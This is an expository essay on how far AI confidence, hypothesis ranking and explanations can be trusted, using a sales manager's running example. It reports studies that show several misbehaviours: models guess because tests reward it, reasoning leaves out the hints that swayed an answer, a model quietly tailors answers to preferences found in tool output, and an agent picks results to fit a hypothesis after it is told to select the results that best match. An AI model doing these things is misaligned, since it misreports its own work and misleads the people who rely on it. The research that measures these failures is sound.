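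Sehwag and colleagues call this strong calibration. A rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a frequency, however, so the experiment shows that the experts could sort their good predictions from their bad ones. They can have given the top feasibility rating to at most about a fifth of the questions, given their overall accuracy of 20 percent and assuming they were right at least 5 percent of the time at every lower rating. One physicist who gave the top rating was predicting a ratio in a particle collision experiment and relied on the value from an earlier run of the same experiment, a close precedent that was a good reason for confidence.

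The models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as more predictable. Their accuracy therefore varied from question to question, but their own confidence ratings did not track it. A laboratory choosing which of these models' predictions to trust would have done better to ask an expert how predictable each result was. A calibration table would not have helped it choose, because the models' accuracy was about 20 percent at every confidence level. Replacing every rating with 20 percent would make the ratings calibrated, but they would no longer distinguish one prediction from another.

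In April 2026, Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard listed the same 15 models, the newest from December 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. The flat ratings may be out of date too, but higher accuracy would not by itself correct them. When the models were given relevant background facts, their accuracy rose by about 3 points on average and their confidence hardly changed.

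### A more favorable test

Models did much better in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts models could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 percent each time would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

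These scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 percent of the time, so it could have scored 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143 by stating 82.7 percent for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5 percent of the time and could have scored 0.208 the same way. The volunteer's confidence therefore better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although one person is a weak basis for comparison.

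The models probably did better here than on *SciPredict* because the limits of their knowledge were easier to detect. A question about a kiosk in Madrid is plainly unanswerable without a photograph, but an unpredictable experiment can look just like a predictable one. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, similarly found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. The system's confidence figures are likely to be least reliable on the questions that are hardest for the manager to check.

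### Why models guess

On most *SciPredict* questions, "I don't know" would have been a better answer than the one the model gave. (People who rely on AI may also become less willing to say it, as a later section discusses.) *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this guessing to two stages of a model's development.

Some facts in a model's pretraining text, such as the birthday of someone mentioned only in one obituary, follow no pattern the model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining is at least about the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. This result applies to models that are calibrated in a weak sense, as pretraining tends to make them, but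 not to a program that always outputs "I don't know", which makes no errors.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they end up favoring versions that guess.

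OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A small version of GPT-5 got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the other 52 percent. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Graders can change this incentive by subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is the confidence they want a model to have before it answers. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

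p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. With a penalty of 1, the small GPT-5 model would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. This is the same rule as the earlier threshold for acting, C/(B + C), with a gain of 1 and a loss of t/(1 − t). The shop owner's threshold of 57 percent corresponds to a penalty of 1.33, because a wrong explanation costs her 1.33 times as much as a right one gains.

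In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question. They tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. If the owner tells her agent how bad errors would be for her, it will probably be somewhat more cautious, but she can't assume that every answer it still gives is above her threshold.

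Training can create the same incentive, because reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also gives nothing for a blank. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions on which further training for reasoning could make models worse at declining to answer. Developers could make declining, or giving an honest probability, worthwhile by including an error penalty or the Brier score in the reward. The model need not lose any knowledge as a result. When the instructions to both models included how errors would count, the small GPT-5 model was more accurate than o4-mini, so it had earlier left blank some questions it could have answered correctly.

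### Three sources of confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. This works with any model, and the figure can apply to a whole claim, but it is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Claude Opus 4.6's stated probabilities covered the whole range in the multiple-choice test, and its answers were right more often when the probability was higher. Still, the argument would explain why a model can state high confidence in the style of an expert without having an expert's reasons.

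Software can also read the probability that the network assigns to each token. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a result showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Multiple-choice questions are a favorable case because each answer is a single letter. An explanation of a fall in sales can begin with "a new competitor", "a rival shop" or "another retailer", and the probability is divided among them. A model might name a competitor as the cause in 80 percent of runs even though no single wording has a probability above 10 percent. In a reasoning model, once the scratchpad names a competitor as the cause, the word "competitor" is almost certain to follow in the answer, however poor the reasoning was.

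Many companies do not give users access to these probabilities, which are often overconfident anyway. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found this overconfidence in models trained to predict which research ideas would succeed. *Decision-Centric Research* cites an earlier study of models tuned on human feedback, in which stated probabilities were often better calibrated than those based on token likelihoods.

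The third method is to run the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and see how often they agree. It is good at catching invented facts. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes how a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give a different, incompatible answer each time. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version in their 2026 experiment. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software kept the first answer, and otherwise it recorded "I don't know". The published scores, with and without a penalty of 1, imply these approximate results for questions that did not mention the scoring rule:

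| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined about a third of the questions. It also removed some correct answers. Of the answers that passed, from 13 percent (Gemini 3 Pro) to 37 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) were wrong. For each of these errors, the model had given two wrong answers and judged them consistent.

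More runs would catch some of these errors, but not the ones a model makes every time. If head office has moved two large accounts to another region's books and the spreadsheet doesn't record the move, every run of the agent could blame the competitor. The stated confidence, the token probabilities and the agreement between runs might all be above 90 percent, because none of them contains information about the move.

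The manager can at least use a calibration table to see how often this happens. If the agent's runs agreed 90 percent of the time on past explanations and only 60 percent of those explanations proved true, the manager should read 90 percent agreement as about 60 percent confidence. Temperature scaling similarly corrects token probabilities by dividing the network's scores by a number fitted to past answers. For a choice between two answers, turning 90 percent into 60 requires a temperature of about 5.4. The correction lowers the agent's confidence in every such explanation, true or false, and it holds only while new questions resemble the old ones. The manager would still have to ask head office about the missing accounts.

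## Choosing among hypotheses and noticing missing ones

A system can produce hundreds of plausible hypotheses in an afternoon, but a laboratory or a sales department can test only a few of them. The true hypothesis may rank too low to be tested, or it may be missing from the list. For example, a list of explanations for a fall in a region's sales may omit that head office moved two accounts to another region's books.

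### Ranking by pairwise comparison

Judges find it hard to score hypotheses one at a time. One judge's 7 is another's 5, and a judge who gives everything a 7 has not ranked anything. Choosing the better of two hypotheses is easier, but 100 hypotheses form 4,950 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model makes do with far fewer comparisons. It gives each hypothesis i a positive strength w_i and assumes that

P(i is preferred to j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

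Suppose a panel of sales staff prefers the competitor explanation to late deliveries in 15 of 20 comparisons, and late deliveries to the price rise in 15 of another 20. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 9/(9 + 3) and 3/(3 + 1) are both 0.75. The model then predicts that the panel would prefer the competitor to the price rise, a pair it never compared, 9/(9 + 1) = 90 percent of the time. Larger sets of comparisons rarely fit exactly, so software estimates the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Elo ratings, which Co-Scientist uses to rank its own ideas, follow the same formula on a different scale.

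The predictions depend only on the ratios between the strengths, so using 90, 30 and 10 would not change them. The model therefore ranks the hypotheses without measuring how likely any of them is to be true, and one comes first even if all three are false.

### The hypotheses that AI systems leave out

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared AI hypotheses with those of working scientists. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. They used the model o3-mini to extract each paper's research question and background and, separately, its authors' hypotheses. They then gave only the question and background to 26 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, and each model proposed as many hypotheses as the paper's authors had.

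The researchers invited 112,101 scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses, all based on a paper the scientist had written. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on its novelty, its feasibility, its probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The response rate was low, at about 6%, but respondents resembled non-respondents in age, output, citations and previous work with AI.

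The largest gap was in what Bao and colleagues call substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. In one example, social scientists predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their feelings about the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted warmer feelings, and o3 predicted warmer feelings among weak partisans and colder ones among strong partisans. No model predicted that feelings would stay the same.

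Authors proposed a null in 0.8 percent of papers, and nearly every model did so in less than 0.4 percent. When the authors had proposed one, no model did in 90.6 percent of cases. The models did respond to the question to some extent. Authors had proposed a null in roughly 4 percent of the papers for which at least one model did, so the share of all papers with a null from some model was about

0.094 × 0.008 / 0.04 ≈ 0.019

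or 2 percent, compared with 9.4 percent where the authors had proposed one.

Bao and colleagues suspect the gap comes from training text, because scientists often leave null results unpublished. Training on human preferences is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. In two of three pairs of models, the version with further training proposed far fewer nulls than the original, and in the third it proposed slightly more.

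The comparison also favors the authors because they often knew early results that no background passage could give a model, although longer passages and web search did not close the gap. In addition, the prompt asked for "publishable" and novel hypotheses, which may have made models less likely to propose null hypotheses, since those are hard to publish. The experiment therefore measured how often models propose a null hypothesis without being asked for one, and a user who asks may well get one.

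A varied list of hypotheses can still lack the null hypothesis. The reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as the scientists' own, while those of the other models were more alike. But the diversity measure depends on how similar the texts are, and "A raises B" and "A has no effect on B" are very similar texts, so including the null may barely change the score.

People can also discard unusual options. The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended much more on how probable they thought it was than on its novelty, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated those hypotheses as no less novel, feasible or probable.

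### AI judges of hypotheses

Using a second AI system to pick the best hypotheses is inexpensive, but the three models that Bao and colleagues tried as judges agreed only weakly with scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only 12 percent of the variation. The models rated almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ones low marks.

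The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this difference could be real, since the models were told to be novel. But the scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so the study has no human comparison to support the difference.

OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research was better at identifying which of two hypotheses a scientist considered more novel when it compared them directly (61 percent of the time) than when it scored each one separately (43 percent). However, the judges' preferences changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

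The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The biology version predicted preferences correctly 69 percent of the time for novelty, 67 percent for probability and 62 percent for feasibility. The trained model was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate than o4-mini Deep Research when the latter compared pairs directly. That is a fairer comparison than one with independent conference reviewers, who agreed about which of two papers was better 61 percent of the time, because the reviewers were doing a different task.

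Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, avoided asking for a judgment at all. Their logit-based scoring measures how predictable a hypothesis is as text. For a hypothesis of n tokens, one version of the score is

S = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | background, question, earlier tokens)

and the hypothesis with the lowest score comes first. The test used 1,323 papers, each with its published hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives, so guessing would succeed 6 percent of the time. Seven small and medium-sized models ranked the published hypothesis first in 33.0 percent of cases on average. GPT-5, which received all 16 and an instruction to rank them, did so in 16.6 percent. The best combination of model and scoring method reached 53.1 percent, but the researchers picked it out of 14 after seeing the results.

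Rajwal and colleagues' figure of 37.4 percent understates how well GPT-5 ranked hypotheses. The figure is the share of pairs in which GPT-5 ranked the published hypothesis above an alternative, and guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-5 listed only its top five hypotheses, and the calculation ranked the published one last whenever it was not among them. Placing it in the middle of the unlisted hypotheses instead gives about 57 percent.

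Logit-based scoring may also reward good writing. Experts wrote the published hypotheses, which may read more smoothly than the alternatives, and the best result came from the smallest model, with one billion parameters. A method that favors predictable text could also rank a true but surprising hypothesis near the bottom.

### Selecting claims that can be checked

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, could check every hypothesis exactly because they used two machine-learning benchmarks for which other researchers had already tabulated the performance of every configuration. A typical hypothesis was that a certain change helps more when another component is present. They also preregistered their main tests, writing down the criteria for success beforehand.

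When Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten claims about one benchmark, an average of 7.9 were true, compared with 6.8 predicted from the calibrated ratings of a panel of other models. When Sonnet instead drafted 30 claims and then, in a separate step, kept ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt, an average of 8.3 were true, compared with only 5.4 predicted from the panel's ratings. The selected claims were about as reliable as those from the first procedure but much less obvious to other models.

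This result is promising, but it depends on a few claims that recurred across runs. Removing the ten most influential ones eliminated the gain over the original direct runs. It is also unclear whether Sonnet followed the instruction to keep only claims it estimated to be at least 55 percent likely. When Yang and Shi asked for its probabilities separately, it gave 73 percent of the kept claims a lower probability than that.

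Selecting for an AI judge's approval had the opposite effect. When an optimizer adjusted the procedure to raise the judge's scores for novelty and quality, the scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. The adjusted procedure banned two kinds of claim as too obvious, and those were the kinds most often true. Yang and Shi tested only one such procedure, but selecting hypotheses by an AI judge's novelty score will probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

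### Choosing proposals and choosing experiments

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether newer models could identify which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had strongly preferred, using 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so anyone using an AI judge should run each comparison in both orders.

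Models did much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how efficiently they choose experiments. On each of eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data, a model proposed an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to propose the next. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. It refused one of the eight problems.

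| Study | Task | What counted as success | Models behind the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Rate hypotheses | Matching the ratings of the paper's authors | Models from 2025 |
| Rajwal and colleagues | Pick one hypothesis out of 16 | Matching the published paper | GPT-5 and seven smaller models |
| Baig and colleagues | Pick the better of two proposals | Matching a researcher's preference | Claude Fable 5 |
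| Yang and Shi | Keep 10 claims out of 30 | Truth, according to complete tables | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose a series of experiments | Measured performance for the computing used | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The newer models account for only part of the difference. Claude Opus 5, which took both of the last two kinds of test, was near chance at choosing between proposals but about as efficient as the best experts on four of the TasteVal problems (1.12 times, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.85). In TasteVal, a model could learn from a score after each experiment, whereas the proposals required a single judgment without feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on those four problems, Opus 5's efficiency fell to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had seen their scores. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, but the manager's situation is closer to the test with hidden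 scores, because the manager has no score for an explanation of northern sales.

TasteVal also leaves out choosing which problem to work on. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky result for an improvement.

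An AI judge that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily wrong, because experts disagree with each other. In Baig and colleagues' data, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53 percent of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only preferences held with strong confidence.

Experts also rate the same idea differently over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The team also tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of the idea rated twice.

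Experts can be wrong even when they all agree. In the test described earlier, experts correctly predicted the results of experiments only about 20 percent of the time. Expert ratings are useful for deciding what to test, but they cannot replace experiments.

### Asking for what is missing

Simple instructions can make models search more widely. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), eleven language models tried to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers and learning whether each set fitted the rule. They often proposed sets that fitted their current guess, which can hide that the guess is wrong. For example, someone who guesses "even numbers" and tries only 8, 10, 12 will never discover that the rule is "increasing numbers". Instructions to do things like consider counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent.

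The manager should start by asking the agent for the null hypothesis, that nothing unusual happened in the north. Suppose a region's quarterly sales normally vary around their trend with a standard deviation of 8 percent. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a fall of at least 12.4 percent will occur in about 6 percent of quarters. A company with four independent regions will see such a fall somewhere in

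1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.22

or 22 percent of quarters, nearly once a year. Another version of the null is that customers bought as much as before and only the records changed. This version would lead the manager to the moved accounts.

The manager should next ask the agent for rival causes, each with an observation that would distinguish it from the others. If the competitor is responsible, the losses should be concentrated near its shop and start after it opened. If deliveries are responsible, the losses should follow the delivery routes. Running the agent repeatedly will produce more candidates. A rule from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next run gives a new explanation as roughly the share of runs whose explanation has appeared only once. If 3 of 20 runs gave an explanation that no other run did, the chance is about 15 percent. But the rule covers only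 explanations that the agent tends to produce, so the manager should also ask people in deliveries and accounts.

The agent should reserve some probability for causes nobody has listed. Suppose it assigns 60 percent to the competitor, 30 percent to late deliveries and 10 percent to the price rise, which leaves nothing for other causes. If the true cause was missing from the agent's list in one out of five past cases, the competitor's probability should fall to 0.8 × 60 = 48 percent. The shop owner's threshold for cutting prices is 57 percent, so this correction would change her decision.

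A request for advice should include the option of doing nothing. If the agent compares price cuts of 5, 10 and 15 percent, one of them will come first even if all three would lose money. Adding "leave prices alone" to the pairwise comparisons shows which cuts the judges consider worse than no cut, because those cuts will have lower Bradley–Terry strengths than that option.

A less probable explanation can be the better one to check first if the check is much cheaper. If exactly one explanation is true and every check is conclusive, the average cost is lowest when explanations are checked in order of probability divided by cost, highest first. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the moved accounts explain the fall, which a £5 phone call would settle, and a 48 percent chance that the competitor does, which would take a £200 survey. Calling first costs an average of £5 + 0.95 × £200 = £195,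 while starting with the survey costs £200 + 0.52 × £5, or about £203. The manager should therefore call head office first, although the competitor is almost ten times as likely to be the cause.

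## Testing the reasons the system gives

Suppose the manager asks the agent why it blames the competitor, and it replies with a clear, page-long argument that the losses began in May, cluster around the new shop, and are largest for products the competitor discounts. This page would be good evidence if a human analyst had written it, because the analyst would probably have had to study the figures first. But a language model can write an equally fluent page for a false conclusion. As an invented example, if it produces a convincing argument for 95 percent of its true explanations and 90 percent of its false ones, a convincing argument raises the probability that an explanation is true from 40 percent to only 41 percent. The argument may still sway the reader much more than that, as a later section discusses.

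### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasons a system states are the ones that produced its answer. When a system explains sales figures to a manager, its explanation depends on more judgments than the manager can verify, and an unfaithful explanation may hide the ones that mattered.

Sometimes a response's reasoning visibly contradicts its answer. Kelly and colleagues, whose test of easy questions was discussed earlier, found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. Most came from small models. In 42 of the cases, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

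Most unfaithfulness is hard to see, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favors one answer, such as the user's own opinion. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29 percent of the runs with a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of these answers for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. An earlier study found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

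A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' intermediate reasoning but 28.6 percent of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgments. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An agent can also pick up hints from the material it reads. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as an email chain. Every model's reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer less often when the preference came through a tool. The share of cases in which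 the answer followed the preference but the reasoning didn't mention that decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages. Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four.

Part of the gap may be harmless, because if models give less weight to preferences in tool output, more of the answers that match those preferences will be coincidences, with no decision to follow them that could be recorded. But if the manager's emails show that the manager suspects the competitor, the agent may favor that view without mentioning the emails.

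Planted hints work less well on the newest models, which often ignore them and so give researchers nothing to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. One model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. If A is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is

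(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

An explanation that raises the predicting models' accuracy from 70 to 80 percent scores 33 percent, because it removes a third of their errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

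Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations scored 28 to 33 percent, and the models' own scored 30 to 36 percent. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information about that model that a borrowed one lacks. But the borrowed explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it probably comes from seeing a plausible reason for that kind of answer.

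*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the evaluation organization METR, argues that most safety analyses may not need a model's written reasoning to be completely faithful. It suggests treating that reasoning as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning. This is more reassuring for long tasks, where a model has to write down intermediate results to use them, than for a quick judgment between two causes, which a model may be able to make without writing anything.

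### Right answers with wrong mechanisms

A faithful argument can still be wrong about the world, even when the result it supports looks right. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this with a simulated particle detector in ice. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of light at one detector could distinguish muons from electrons. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At 10 meters, this share is about 37 percent for muons and 17 percent for electrons, because part of the muon's straight track sends a sharp burst of light toward the detector.

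Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, and two Gemini 2.5 models attempted it eight times in total. In five of the Claude runs, the agent received the research question with no suggested measure, and none of the five found a measure that worked at all distances. Three calculated the share of photons in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own time span. At 10 meters, this share was 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons. The agents explained the difference by saying that electrons produce a sharper front of light.

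Their own data contradicted this explanation. Electrons produced about eight times as many photons, so a few late photons stretched the time span and left most of the light in its first quarter. The measure reflected the number of photons. At 25 meters, where both particles produced only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

Another five Claude runs began with a false statement that electrons have more early light. All five rejected it after looking at the data. One then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that the muon's track alone would produce 10 to 15 nanoseconds of spread. Its own table showed 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 meters, hardly more than for electrons. A Gemini agent claimed that electron light always spreads more, although its own results showed the opposite at 20 and 25 meters.

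Eulig found a right-looking result with a wrong mechanism in four of the 20 Claude runs and three of the eight Gemini runs, and proposes scoring AI scientists on three separate axes:

- Task outcome is whether the result is correct.
- Mechanism fidelity is whether the explanation is correct and holds everywhere the agent says it does.
- Epistemic honesty is whether the agent states its uncertainty and limits, and changes its mind when the evidence goes against it.

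One score is not enough, because an agent can be honest about a statement it is given and still be wrong about its own mechanism. For example, the agent rejected the false statement about electrons but then defended the spread of arrival times.

Eulig classified all the runs alone, the models are no longer current, and the paper claims that this failure exists but not that it is common or rare. It may be rarer on problems with a single definite answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions by three models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. In one of these, the question was whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "lowers", but its reason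 was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

A physics student with the right answer may not need the right argument, but a manager trying to win back customers needs to know why they left. A price cut will bring them back only if they left for a cheaper competitor.

### Opening the source and rerunning the code

The quickest test is to open the source behind the most important claim. If the agent cites a news article for the competitor's opening, the manager should check that the shop opened in May, and in a place where it could take customers from the northern shops. Even in the Kosmos audit, experts rejected nearly one in five statements drawn from the literature.

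The next test is to rerun the code, which is possible only if the code is available. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 published figures on immigration and support for social policy. Given the original code, both agents matched the figures exactly and exposed a misprint in the published table. Given only the data and a description of the methods, they exactly matched about 1 percent or fewer, although they got the direction and statistical significance right for 69 percent (Claude Code) and 78 percent (Codex).

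The description had left out several small choices, including how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the household income data. A sales analysis involves similar choices, such as whether to subtract returned goods. If a colleague's separately written analysis gives a fall of 9 percent instead of 12.4, the cause may be an undocumented choice rather than a mistake, and the code will show which it was.

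The manager can give this work to a second agent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested the same two agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with the original data and code, and concluded that the agents are beginning to carry out established analyses reliably. The study leaves to later work the question of whether they can choose the right analysis.

### Repeating and rewording the question

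Repeating a question shows whether the answer depends on chance. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, scores fell when models had to answer four variants of a question correctly four times each. Results from three of the 18 models show that repetition and rewording contributed very differently to that fall.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries | Right on all four tries of all four variants |
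|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Repeating a question exposes many of the errors of GPT-6 Luna, a small model, but few of those of GPT-6.2 Astra, a better one. Astra failed at least one of four tries on 2.5 percent of the questions and failed all four on 2.1 percent. When it got a question wrong, it usually did so every time, so someone who repeated the question would have seen four matching wrong answers. Luna failed at least one try on 39.1 percent of the questions and all four on 14.6 percent.

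Rewording the question works better. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the question groups with any failure had only one among the four variants, so anyone who asked all four would usually have seen one answer that did not fit with the others. The manager can reword the question in ways that should not change the explanation, such as listing the shops in a different order, renaming them or asking about "the northern decline" instead of "the fall in sales".

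Rewording has limits too. Kelly and colleagues could tell which variant had gone wrong because these questions had known answers. The manager would know only that the answers conflict. Rewording also can't reveal the two accounts that head office moved if the spreadsheet doesn't record them.

### Changing one assumption

In a changed-assumption test, the answer should change if it depends on the assumption. Suppose the agent attributes the losses to the competitor and gives as its reason that they cluster around the new shop. The manager can start a fresh run with a copy of the figures in which the same total loss is spread evenly over the region. If the agent still attributes the losses to the competitor with the same confidence, the clustering probably did not produce its answer. This is a small-scale version of Mayne and colleagues' test.

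The manager can also change the request but keep the same data. In their main experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, along with data that 73 human research teams had already analyzed. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. The researchers separated the agent's estimates (the size and direction of the effect in each statistical model) from its verdict (whether the hypothesis was supported).

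The estimates came from different methods but broadly agreed with the human teams' results. Claude Code produced 1,058 of them and Codex 359, and most could not be distinguished from zero. Claude Code reported support for the hypothesis in two runs and Codex in three.

The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favor of the hypothesis rose from two to 18 out of 20. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent. With 20 runs, that rise could be due to chance or a modest real shift. Codex's verdicts in favor rose only from three to five.

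Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by not setting a rule in advance for what would count as support. Under the original request, many of its plans included such a rule, for example that at least four of six effects had to be negative and significant. Under the new request, 12 of the 20 plans had none, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended with a verdict of support.

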